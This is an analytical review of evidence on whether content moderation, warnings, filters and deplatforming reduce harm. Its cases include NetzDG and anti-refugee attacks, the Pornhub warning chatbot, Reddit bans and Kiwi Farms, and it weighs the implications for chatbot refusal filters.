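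A much larger experiment, covering 8 million people on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, suggests that exposure is a poor guide to behaviour. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts for some users. Those users saw 27% less hateful content about minorities, but they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts. They also used the platform 35% less. Random selection is not a filter, but the result shows why a developer can't assume that harmful conduct falls in proportion to exposure.

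Other experiments have measured effects on political attitudes. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment with 1,256 US users of X in which filtering out hostile and antidemocratic posts made people feel less negative about the opposing party. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, followed 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US presidential election and tested five changes to their feeds. One change, which moved toxic posts down and constructive ones up, reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, a very small effect. Across all five changes, the researchers found no effect on well-being or on support for partisan violence. The changes relied on an extension that did not work on phones, so the study could have missed a larger effect. Support for violence was measured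 by survey, so even a clear fall would not have shown that there were fewer attacks.

One experiment did measure a health outcome, and it found harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. For half of the control group, the extension hid a similar share of content at random, to test whether missing posts alone caused problems. Hiding toxic content raised a combined score for anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25). It also raised the share of people above a standard cutoff for moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding content at random had no such effect.

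People who had toxic posts hidden from them also reported more loneliness. The researchers suggest that hostile posts often come from people the user knows or sides with, so hiding them takes away some social contact. The increase in symptoms was larger among people who saw more posts from peers, which fits this explanation.

I would not put much weight on the exact size of the effect. Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled were in the main analysis, although dropout did not differ between the groups. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a far larger sample. The 2022 experiment also found none, though only 384 of its participants could be matched to the final survey. The 2026 trial also measured only readers, and the people attacked in toxic posts may well benefit when those posts are removed. Still, the trial shows that a filter might harm some users even when it classifies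 content correctly. This result can't be extended to suicide risk, because the researchers left out the depression questionnaire's item on suicidal thoughts for ethical reasons.

### Warnings to people looking for illegal material

Someone who makes a harmful request to a chatbot is looking for something, unlike a person who comes across toxic posts in a feed. Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues have tested warnings on people who were also looking for something. They built honeypots, fake websites that appear to offer what a visitor wants and record whether the visitor tries to enter.

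*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether warning messages would deter people seeking "barely legal" pornography, a proxy for child sexual abuse material. It randomly assigned 419 people to five conditions. A later trial, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022), used a site that offered men free pornography if they uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Of the 528 men, 60% of those who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal, and 38% of those who saw the same message with an animation.

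If the three groups were about the same size, the 17-point effect of the text warning has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The five-point gap between the two warnings could easily be due to chance. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews research on crime prevention, rates these warnings "effective" based on more than one study. But their effect was on the share of people who clicked to enter. A man who turned back may have given up or opened another site.

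Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, studied warnings on Pornhub. From February 2021, the site showed UK users a warning when they entered a search term associated with child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot with prewritten replies. The warning and the chatbot both directed people to Stop It Now, a free and anonymous support service.

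Of about 2.2 million sessions with at least one warning, almost 82% had only one. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that many of these users stopped searching because of the warning, but without a comparison group that saw no warning, the figure can't show how many did. Sessions were tied to browser cookies rather than people, so users who switched to private browsing would also appear to have stopped. So would those who left for another site or had searched only once by mistake.

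The share of searches that triggered a warning is more informative:

| Period | What users saw | Share of searches triggering a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only, with new wording | 0.088% |

The rise when Pornhub switched the chatbot off in July 2023 suggests that the chatbot had been helping, but Pornhub had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the previous two months. After the chatbot returned in August, the share did not differ significantly from its level in the original warning-only period, which is hard to explain if the chatbot had caused the earlier fall. The evaluators had no data from before the first warning, so they could not estimate the effect of the warning itself. They conclude that reThink contributed to a decline in searches. It may have, but their design cannot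 separate its effect from those of other changes over the same two years. They also do not know whether people went to other sites or the dark web.

### Household filters

Household internet filters are closer to a silent block, since they stop a page from loading and usually do little to persuade anyone. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, Przybylski and Nash asked caregivers whether they used a filter and interviewed adolescents about what they had seen online. They first analysed existing data on 13,176 people in the European Union, then ran a study of 1,004 British adolescents and caregivers, with the analysis planned in advance.

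The Oxford Internet Institute's *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography* reports that filtering explained less than 0.5% of the variation in whether a young person had encountered sexual material. An effect of that size could still mean a difference of as much as seven percentage points in exposure between homes with and without filters, if half of homes have a filter and half of adolescents are exposed. The same study estimates that between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter to protect one adolescent, a reduction of about one to six percentage points. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, based on 1,030 home interviews, found that filters did not reduce upsetting experiences online, according to the institute.

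None of these surveys assigned filters at random. Parents may install a filter because their child has already seen the kind of material it blocks, which would make filters look less effective than they are. If unusually careful parents are more likely to install filters, that would bias the result the other way. An advantage of the surveys over the browser experiments is that they covered exposure in general, not just on the filtered sites. Adolescents can see the same material on a phone or at a friend's house, which may be why a browser extension cut exposure by 73% on three sites while household filters barely changed exposure overall.

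### How far the measurements went

| What researchers measured | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure on the filtered sites | Hiding toxic posts | 73% less toxicity |
| Exposure from any source | Household filters | Little or no reduction |
| Next action on the same site | Warning on a honeypot site | 43% or 38% tried to enter, compared with 60% |
| Later conduct on the same platform | Deleting Facebook comments | About half as many violations over a week |
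| Later conduct on the same platforms | Hiding toxic posts | Users' own posts 25% to 30% less toxic |
| Political attitudes | Changing feeds | Slightly less hostility, no detectable change in support for violence |
| Symptoms of anxiety and depression | Hiding toxic posts | Increase of 0.15 standard deviations |

Only the last row shows an offline outcome, and it was measured by questionnaire. None of these studies counted assaults, suicide attempts or cases of child abuse. The most favourable results were measured on the platform that did the blocking, so people who went elsewhere can be mistaken for people who stopped.

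### Warning, referral or silent block

None of the experiments compared a warning with a silent block, so they can't show which works better. The honeypot warnings let people continue to the site. A silent block would have kept them all out, but it might not have stopped them from trying another site.

The Facebook study comes closest to isolating the effect of a warning. Facebook warns people when it deletes their comments but not when it hides them, and only deletion changed what people did later. However, Facebook hides and deletes comments at different scores, and deletion removes a comment more completely, so the warning may not have caused the difference.

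A warning could make a large difference if it persuades people to stop looking. If nine in ten blocked people would otherwise find equivalent help elsewhere, a warning that persuaded a tenth of them to give up would lower the substitution rate from 0.9 to 0.81 and nearly double the number of incidents averted. The honeypot trials suggest that a warning can deter some people, but someone planning a serious attack is probably more committed than a man curious about a pornography site. A warning also reveals that the request triggered the filter, which may help the person rephrase it.

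The evidence for referrals is weaker. Pornhub displayed the reThink chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to 490 recorded visits to the Stop It Now website, about one for every 5,700 displays. The evaluators linked 68 calls and chats to the project. Those contacts may have been valuable, and adding a message costs little, but referral on this scale could not have changed what most users did. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) describes a honeypot trial with 474 young men that compared therapeutic messages with a deterrent one. It tested whether the messages dissuaded the men from visiting the site, not whether referrals led anyone to get help.

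### From public posts to private requests

Deleting a Facebook comment stops other people from reading it and replying in kind, which is probably why violations fell across whole threads. Blocking a chatbot's answer can't have this effect on other people, because the answer usually has only one reader.

The timing of the harm also differs. A threatening comment can hurt its target as soon as they read it, so removing it early directly prevents some of that harm. Instructions for an attack cause no damage until someone acts on them, and by then a person who was blocked may have found them elsewhere.

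The pornography studies are a better match because they involve private searches by people who want something specific. But watching a video or entering a site takes seconds, while planning an attack can take months, with many chances to try another source. The results also can't be applied directly to someone who asks a chatbot about suicide, because a message about breaking the law is very different from one meant to keep a distressed person talking.

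The Facebook result, that deletion roughly halved violations over a week, is the easiest to misuse. A developer who concluded from it that blocking halves harmful behaviour would be assuming that a would-be attacker responds like someone who posted a borderline comment in public.

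## Natural experiments linking online content rules to offline violence

None of the platform experiments counted attacks on people. Some natural experiments have, by following what happened to violence after online rules changed.

The most detailed natural experiment concerns Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG. More than 1.3 million refugees entered the country in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on refugees and their housing rose sharply. The justice minister accused social media companies of leaving hateful posts up. The law, in force from October 2017, required platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint. From January 2018, companies that failed to comply risked fines of up to €50 million. Twitter received almost 500,000 complaints that year and removed at least 50,000 tweets.

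NetzDG relied on users' complaints, unlike the automatic filters AI developers run. But it changed what millions of people could read, and other organisations were already counting the attacks.

### Less toxic tweets

In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) first checked whether the law changed what people posted. They collected tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee, then used a Google classifier to score each tweet's toxicity from 0 to 1.

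Comparing scores before and after the law would mix its effect with everything else in the news. Difference-in-differences deals with this by using a second group that the law should have affected less:

**effect = change in the more affected group − change in the less affected group**

Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption.

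Jiménez Durán and colleagues defined the more affected group in two ways. Among users whose earlier tweets put them in the most toxic quarter, toxicity fell by 0.073 relative to other users, or 19% of the average before the law. That is roughly how much the toxicity of a demand to expel refugees drops if it no longer calls them scum. Among followers of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that campaigned against refugees, the fall was about 5%.

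The 5% figure is more trustworthy because it comes from the AfD comparison, which doesn't select people by their past scores. Someone whose few tweets about refugees in 2016 and 2017 happened to be unusually nasty will usually look milder later, with or without the law. This regression to the mean would produce both patterns the study found among toxic users, a sudden drop as soon as the period used to pick them ended and larger drops among those picked for being more extreme.

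Both figures also rely on Twitter's archive, which returned only tweets that still existed. The average could therefore have fallen because Twitter deleted the worst tweets, because people wrote more mildly, or both. Deleting a tweet protects later readers, but not those who saw it before it was removed. Since the data leave out deleted tweets, they make people's feeds look milder than they were.

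The law does not seem to have driven users away overall. Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared traffic to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube with traffic to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, in Germany and in 35 other countries. The number of people using the four regulated platforms in Germany rose by 8.1% relative to both the other sites and the other countries. The exact figure is uncertain because Netflix and Amazon are very different from social networks and the data began only nine months before the law. Far-right users may also have left while others joined.

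### Fewer attacks on refugees

The offline part of the study used 10,080 anti-refugee incidents recorded by two German non-profit organisations between 2016 and 2019. About three-quarters of the information came from police data. Most incidents involved damage to refugee housing, and 1,693 were assaults.

NetzDG applied everywhere in Germany at once, so the researchers had no unaffected towns to use for comparison. Instead, they compared 4,466 municipalities by the share of residents who had interacted with the AfD's Facebook page. The average was about 3 per 10,000 inhabitants, with a standard deviation of about 2. If removing hateful posts prevents attacks, attacks should fall most where the most people were reading such posts.

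With invented numbers of incidents per municipality per quarter, the calculation looks like this:

| Municipalities | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many AfD followers | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Few AfD followers | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −0.15 |

The real analysis used each municipality's own number of followers per head instead of two groups:

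**incidents = θ × followers × after + municipality effect + quarter effect + controls + error**

Here "after" is 1 once the law is in force and 0 before. The municipality effect absorbs lasting differences between places, and the quarter effect absorbs changes that affect the whole country equally. θ measures how much more incidents fell where the AfD had more followers.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues report that incidents fell by 1% for each standard deviation of AfD following. The result held after controlling for voting, internet access and general Facebook use, and it was stronger where AfD followers had posted more. An earlier 2022 version of the paper found no similar fall in theft, robbery or drug offences, so a general drop in crime in those places is a less likely explanation.

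### How many incidents is 1%?

Before the law, the average municipality had 0.19 incidents a quarter, so 100 municipalities had about 76 a year. A 1% reduction is less than one incident a year across all 100.

The study's other estimates imply a larger effect. The main analysis replaces the number of incidents with its inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is also defined at zero. The estimate of −0.009 would mean a fall of about 0.9% only if every municipality had dozens of incidents. Most had none in a typical quarter, and going from zero incidents to one raises the transformed value by 0.88, so the estimate can't be read as a percentage.

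When the researchers used plain counts, each additional standard deviation of AfD following was associated with 0.022 fewer incidents per municipality per quarter. That is about 12% of the average before the law, or about nine incidents a year across the 100 municipalities. Plain counts give more weight to places with many incidents, and one municipality had 115 in a single quarter. Even so, the headline figure of 1% probably understates what the study estimated.

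Neither figure gives a national total. If the law prevented the same number of attacks everywhere, the quarter effects would absorb the reduction and θ would be zero.

### Attacks were already falling

The averages imply about 850 incidents a quarter before the law and about 460 afterwards. The method removes a fall that is the same size everywhere, but not one that is the same proportion everywhere. In the invented table, incidents halved in both groups, yet the calculation shows the law preventing 0.15 incidents where the AfD had many followers, because those places started with more incidents. The real data are just as uneven. The 25% of municipalities with the most AfD followers per head averaged 0.33 incidents a quarter over the whole period, and the 25% with the fewest averaged 0.04.

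Jiménez Durán and colleagues reply that the inflow of refugees had slowed by March 2016, well before the law, and that the gap between more and less exposed places did not narrow significantly in the seven quarters before it. The second point is stronger, because incidents were already falling from their peak in early 2016, and a purely proportional decline should have narrowed the gap then too.

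They also argue that a general decline should have been steeper where many people voted for the AfD, whereas incidents fell less in those places. This evidence is weaker because incidents fell more there in the 2022 version's preferred analysis, and the direction of the difference depends on which other controls the model includes. A model of proportional changes, such as a Poisson regression, would be a more direct test.

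The timing also slightly weakens the case. Incidents in more exposed places dropped in the last quarter of 2017, before any company could be fined. In the 2022 version, AfD followers' tweets did not become clearly less toxic until the following quarter. The researchers suggest that Facebook acted sooner than Twitter. By December 2017, Facebook was removing more than 80% of the hateful content reported to it, compared with 45% at Twitter. Their explanation is plausible, but the AfD had also just entered parliament, so politics in its strongholds was changing at the same time.

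The estimates moved between versions, though the main offline result moved little:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in toxicity, AfD followers | 8% | 4% or 5% | 5% |
| Fall in toxicity, most toxic users | Not reported | 19% (top tenth) | 19% (top quarter) |
| Fall in incidents per standard deviation, as described | 0.8 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points | 1% |
| Fewer hate crimes a year, compared with other countries | Not reported | About 250 | About 250 |

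The 2023 version reported the 19% figure for the most toxic tenth of users, while the 2024 version reported it for the most toxic quarter, which is another reason not to rely on that figure. The paper does not seem to have been published in a journal. Schwarz (2025) still listed it as a working paper in a CV updated that July, and the economics index IDEAS showed no journal version in June 2026.

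### A synthetic Germany

The estimate of 250 fewer hate crimes a year comes from a different method, called synthetic control. It covers violent hate crimes of every kind, not only those against refugees, and compares Germany with other countries. No single country resembled Germany closely enough, so the researchers built a weighted average of several:

1. Take the yearly hate crime rates of 21 countries that had no such law.
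2. Choose weights, none negative and adding up to 1, so that the weighted average follows Germany's rate as closely as possible before the law.
3. Keep the weights fixed and follow the average forward. This "synthetic Germany" is the estimate of what would have happened without NetzDG.
4. Subtract its rate from the real one.

From 2018 to 2020, Germany had about 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 inhabitants each year than its synthetic control. In a country of 83 million people, that is about 250 fewer crimes a year, or roughly a sixth of the 2016 level.

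To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the other countries as if it had passed the law. Germany's fall was the most extreme of the 22, after adjusting for how well the method had fitted each country beforehand. This gives a P value of 1 in 22, or 0.045, but the test counts only falls. When rises count too, the P value is 0.227, because four countries without the law departed from their synthetic versions at least as sharply as Germany did, evidently for other reasons.

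Lithuania makes up 55% of synthetic Germany. Its hate crime rate closely matched Germany's before 2017, but it had no comparable influx of refugees, so there was less reason to expect its rate to come back down. Leaving Lithuania out barely changes the estimate, while leaving out other countries one at a time gives estimates from about 120 to 400 fewer crimes. The result is stronger if the data stop in 2019, before the pandemic, because Germany then ranks first even when increases are counted as well as decreases.

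In this comparison, a drop caused by the end of the refugee crisis would look much like one caused by the law. The municipal analysis is less likely to confuse the two, because all its municipalities went through the same crisis. Together the two methods make it more likely than not that the law prevented some attacks, but they don't show how many.

### Did the discussion move to encrypted chats?

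Blocked people can go elsewhere, and some articles cite a study as evidence that German extremists did. One of these, Human x AI Europe's *Germany's NetzDG* (2026), published by a conference organiser, reports that a 2025 Chapman University study found evidence that the law had pushed anti-immigration discussion into private encrypted spaces.

In *Echo Chambers in Encryption*, a poster from a student symposium, Campbell (2025) analysed a survey of 5,119 German voters taken before the 2021 election and found that people who used Telegram or WhatsApp for politics were more likely to support the AfD. According to Human x AI Europe, the odds were about four times as high for Telegram and about twice as high for WhatsApp.

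A single survey taken four years after the law can't show that anyone moved. It has no data from before 2017 and no comparison with a country that lacked such a law. AfD supporters may always have preferred these apps, or taken them up for other reasons. ISD (2024), an organisation that studies extremism, describes how the German far right built on resistance to Covid restrictions. That could have brought many of its supporters to Telegram by 2021.

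Some displacement is still likely. ISD's *Escape Routes* (2022) examined how far-right groups used alternative platforms to get around NetzDG. But *New Report* (2021), by the British campaign group HOPE not hate, concluded that Facebook was still one of the AfD's most important platforms for reaching voters. The party could keep its audience there while its more extreme supporters organised elsewhere.

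Displacement undermines the tweet results much more than the offline ones. If people left Twitter and planned an attack on Telegram, the tweets would look cleaner, but the attack would still appear in the incident data. Attack counts therefore reflect the effects of any displacement that happened by 2019, which the platform experiments could not capture.

### Outages and rollbacks

Before Müller and Schwarz studied NetzDG, their paper *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2019; journal version 2021) found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose, attacks rose more in municipalities where people used social media heavily. The correlation disappeared during major Facebook and internet outages, which have nothing to do with how people feel about refugees. This suggests that Facebook did not merely reflect local anger. The correlation was also weaker when other news distracted people, and posts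 on other subjects did not predict attacks.

The outages are good evidence that social media contributed to violence, but weaker evidence about the effects of moderation, because an outage removes hateful posts along with replies, messages from friends and the ability to arrange meetings.

The earlier work also provides a check on the estimates of NetzDG's effect. According to Jiménez Durán and colleagues, it associated one standard deviation of AfD following with a 10% higher chance of an incident in a given week. They consider the 1% reduction from NetzDG plausible by comparison, since the law made AfD followers' tweets only about 5% less toxic. The 12% from plain counts is harder to believe, because a modest change in tone would have to remove more than the whole difference associated with AfD following. It could still be right, since the 10% and 12% measure slightly different things and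 the law may have removed the few posts that mattered most. But if places with more attacks had further to fall, that would also explain a figure that large.

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the related question of how exposure to hate affects individuals and communities. Evidence that exposure is harmful would strengthen the case for removing posts, but the benefit would still depend on how much removal reduced people's total exposure and whether it did so for those most likely to attack someone.

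Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán note in *Moderating Without Censuring* that Facebook and Twitter have recently cut back their moderation, and that it is unclear whether the German results would hold elsewhere. These cutbacks may provide another test, because if stricter rules reduced attacks, looser ones might increase them, especially where many people follow extreme accounts.

Neither rollback is as clean a natural experiment as NetzDG. Twitter's owner, staff, ranking system and mix of users all changed after October 2022. Meta loosened Facebook's rules in January 2025, the month a new US administration took office with immigration high on its agenda, and that alone could have raised or lowered hate crimes. A count of hateful posts is an output measure, so it would not show whether either rollback affected offline violence.

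### When restriction could increase violence

Restricting violent or risky material can also make people less safe if it changes how they spend their time or where they go. In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, Dahl and DellaVigna (2009) compared assaults in the United States from 1995 to 2004 on days when violent films drew large audiences with those on days when they drew small ones. There were fewer assaults on the days with large audiences, even though laboratory experiments had found that violent media made people more aggressive. For every extra million people watching a violent film, violent crime fell by 1.1% to 1.3% between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by more in the hours after that.

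Their explanation is that violent films attract people who are more likely than average to get into fights, and keep them in a cinema and away from drink for the evening. They estimate that these films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They found no rise in crime over the following three weeks, but could not measure whether years of violent films make people more violent, which is what many critics worry about. The films may well have had a small harmful effect that the benefit of an evening indoors outweighed.

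The finding bears on filters because an abrupt refusal also changes what someone does next. After a refusal, someone angry at midnight might keep typing, go to bed or go out looking for someone. But we can't apply the size of the effect to chatbots, because they don't physically keep people in their seats for two hours as a cinema does.

Craigslist, a classified advertising site, opened an "erotic services" section in different US cities at different times and closed it in 2010. In a working paper called *Craigslist Reduced Violence Against Women*, first circulated in 2017, Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp used the staggered openings for a difference-in-differences analysis. They estimated that the section reduced the number of women killed by 10% to 17%, and suggested this was because sex workers could move off the street and screen their clients. If so, removing the advertisements would have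 made sex work more dangerous.

An effect that large is doubtful. The estimate covers all women killed, not just sex workers. If the section protected only sex workers, they would have to make up at least 10% of female victims, even if it had prevented every one of their killings. Craigslist also did not choose cities at random, so homicide trends in the cities that got the section early might have differed anyway. The mechanism remains plausible, but the figure is too doubtful to use in estimating the effect of a content rule.

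### Groups of attackers and private chats

The German result's relevance to AI filters depends on how NetzDG prevented attacks, if it did. People who read fewer hateful posts may have come to dislike refugees less. Jiménez Durán and colleagues tested this with a large household survey that asked the same people about refugees in 2016 and 2018. Social media users' attitudes did not improve relative to those of non-users. The relative change was −0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.020 to 0.004. AfD supporters showed no improvement either, although the survey included few of them.

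The other possibility is that moderation made it harder for attackers to find each other and plan together. The researchers could determine the number of attackers for only 9% of incidents. In that subset, the estimated reduction was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, which they take as a sign that the law disrupted coordination. Müller and Schwarz (2025) write more firmly in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* that the law disrupted "the channels that turn hatred into violence".

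Coordination is the better supported of the two explanations, since the survey counts against a change in attitudes, but the larger fall in group attacks is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Group attacks seem to have been more common than solo attacks in the coded incidents, so a fall twice as large in absolute terms may be no larger in proportion. The coded incidents may also not be typical, because police and journalists are more likely to know how many people took part when there were witnesses or arrests.

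Coordination among attackers is also the explanation that applies least to AI. On a public page, someone who wants to attack a refugee shelter can see that others are just as angry, find people to join them and agree on a date. One person's private conversation with a chatbot includes no other potential attackers, so there is no group for a filter to break up. Attacks by a single person are the closest match in the German data. They fell too, but by a smaller absolute amount, and thousands of strangers who shared their views may have encouraged even those attackers. A chatbot could also encourage a lone attacker or explain how to carry out the attack, but the German study measured neither effect.

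## Where people go when content or accounts are removed

Someone whom a filter blocks can give up, reword the request, move to another service, or come back under a new account. How often people do each of these, and how often it works, determines the substitution rate (s in the formula for incidents averted). Here is an invented example with 100 blocked people, sorted by the last thing they tried:

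| Response | People | Get equivalent help |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 40 | 0 |
| Reword the request | 25 | 10 |
| Move to another service | 30 | 24 |
| Return under a new account | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 35 |

Only the 24 people who moved found another source. The 11 who reworded or returned got the help from the same system, and the other 65 did not get it, however recall is measured. Most developers measure recall per request, in which case the 11 must be counted in s, making it 0.35. If a developer measures recall per person, the 11 already count as people the filter missed, so s is 24 out of the remaining 89, or 0.27.

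The result in this example depends most on how many people give up. If the 40 people who gave up had moved instead, and had done as well as the others who moved, s would be 0.67 and the filter would avert about half as many incidents. The best evidence on who gives up and who moves comes from social media, where researchers can follow accounts after a platform closes a community.

### People who stayed on Reddit

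Reddit is a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits. In 2015 it adopted an anti-harassment policy and closed several subreddits, including r/FatPeopleHate and the racist r/CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to study what members of those two did next. More accounts than expected went inactive, and those who stayed on Reddit cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The subreddits they moved to did not become more hateful.

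Some members tried to open replacement subreddits, but Reddit quickly shut them down, according to the review of earlier research in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021). Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, had more success. After Reddit banned the forum in November 2017, an older subreddit called r/Braincels reportedly became popular, until Reddit banned that too.

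In June 2020 Reddit closed nearly 2,000 subreddits at once. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular ones, comparing their comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after. About 15.6% never commented again. In 14 of the 15 subreddits, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed on Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but the toxicity of 5% of users rose by more than 70%.

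The 80% and 6.6% figures measure different things. Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted words typical of the two banned forums, which members had less reason to use once the forums were gone. Cima and colleagues scored the general toxicity of comments. Their study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many regular users would have left Reddit or become much more toxic within seven months anyway. An account that goes silent may belong to someone who stopped posting, moved to another site, or came back under another name.

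### Communities that moved

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied r/Incels and r/The_Donald, two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and Reddit stopped most of its members from posting in February 2020. The researchers collected everything people posted on Reddit in the 120 days before each move and on the new site in the 120 days after.

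| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting, before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting, after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments, before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts and comments, after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |

The number of people fell by 52% and 87%, but the number of posts fell by only 10% for r/The_Donald and rose by 15% for r/Incels. The study's main conclusion is still that both moves significantly reduced posting, because Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fitted a trend line to each community's activity on Reddit and measured how far activity dropped below that line after the move. On the day of the ban, the trend line for r/Incels was at about 4,800 posts a day, and the fitted level on the new site was about 2,200. Posting on the new site then kept growing.

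If r/Incels would have kept growing on Reddit, the ban prevented many posts. But people the community targets would have found about as many posts about themselves as before. For r/The_Donald, the gap closed within about four months. The researchers attribute this to the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, because the recovery disappears when they leave out the later data. The protests might well have increased posting on Reddit too.

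The people who moved were mostly those who had already posted the most. Among users with the same name on both sites, posting fell by about 43% for r/The_Donald and 31% for r/Incels, so the move does not seem to have made committed users more active. Some signs of radicalisation did rise among the r/The_Donald users whom the researchers could match. The toxic share of their posts grew by about 32%, and they used "we" and "they" more. For r/Incels, the changes in toxicity and in these pronouns were not significant.

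Whether the move reduced the total number of toxic posts depends on which measure of posting is right. If each post is 32% more likely to be toxic, the number of toxic posts falls by about a third if posting halves, but rises by about a fifth if posting falls by only a tenth.

Some people join a banned community's new site but also keep posting on the original platform. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (Russo, Verginer and colleagues, 2022) paired each Reddit user who did this with a similar member who stayed only on Reddit, then compared how the two changed over the following 18 weeks. The study covered 1,016 pairs from r/The_Donald, 286 from r/Incels and 176 from r/GenderCritical, a forum hostile to transgender people.

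The people who used both sites became more toxic on Reddit than their counterparts, by 23%, 20% and 41% respectively. The timing suggests that the new sites contributed. Most of these people first posted there between eight and twelve weeks after the ban, and the gap began to widen faster around then. But people may have joined because they were becoming angrier, and matching them on earlier behaviour can't rule that out.

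Russo and colleagues also found that toxicity rose in both groups after the bans, whereas Cima and colleagues found a small fall among those who stayed. Both results may be right for the people each team studied, because the matched sample was designed so that half its members had joined a fringe site, and the two teams used different classifiers.

After a chatbot refuses a question, the user may take it to another service but keep using the chatbot for homework and recipes. The AI developer could easily conclude that the user gave up on the question, because the chatbot's logs would look the same in either case.

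### The Kiwi Farms disruption

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment, often of transgender and autistic people. Some of their targets have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent police to the home of a Canadian activist. She started a campaign against the forum, and over the next few months companies that supplied its security, web addresses and network connections stopped serving it. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the effects using the forum's 10.1 million posts, its Telegram channels and estimates of its web traffic.

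The forum went silent for about a week in September and again in October. Members moved to Telegram almost at once, and on some days the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum had before. Members returned when the forum came back, and activity on Telegram faded. Posting on the forum's main rival did not change significantly. By the end of the year, the forum's posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half.

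Vu and colleagues estimate that 87% of casual users left but half of the core members stayed. The takedown also drew attention to the forum, and searches for it rose sevenfold when the security company Cloudflare dropped it. Newcomers became increasingly toxic in their first weeks. The data end two months after the forum's second return, too early to tell whether the fall lasted.

### A smaller audience is not the same as fewer harmful acts

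*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) offers the widest view of displacement. It covers 165 occasions on which a large platform banned or suspended one of 101 influencers. Instead of following accounts, the researchers measured attention by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which don't depend on where the influencer went next. Using difference-in-differences, they compared influencers who had just lost an account with those who would lose one later.

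Twelve months after a ban, attention to the banned person was 63% lower on Google (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and 43% lower on Wikipedia (24% to 57%). Temporary suspensions also reduced attention. The researchers consider these estimates a lower bound, because the scandal behind a ban usually draws attention to the person. But the estimates could be too high if platforms tend to ban people at the height of their fame, when attention would soon have faded anyway.

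These large effects make it unlikely that whole audiences followed influencers elsewhere. But a devoted follower who now reads an influencer on Telegram doesn't need to search for that person. The study measured how many people were interested but didn't track what any of them did.

Membership can fall much more than harassment because a few people often cause most of the harm. Suppose a forum has 900 casual members who commit a tenth of the harassment and 100 core members who commit the rest. If 87% of the casual members and half of the core members leave, as at Kiwi Farms, membership falls by 83% but harassment falls by only 54%, even if nobody who stays harasses more than before. If the remaining core members commit twice as much as before, harassment falls by only about 9%.

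Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the harmful acts themselves, which is possible for denial-of-service attacks, an online crime that overwhelms a website with traffic. Vu and colleagues note that when the FBI took down services selling these attacks, the volume of attacks dropped significantly, but the market recovered quickly. A researcher who stopped counting soon after the takedown would have overestimated its effect.

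### Blocking one source or many

When Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, Parler's users did not reduce their overall use of fringe platforms, according to research that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite in the influencer study. Other fringe platforms were still available to them. The clearest evidence that the number of sites blocked matters comes from online piracy, where courts have blocked one site on some occasions and dozens on others.

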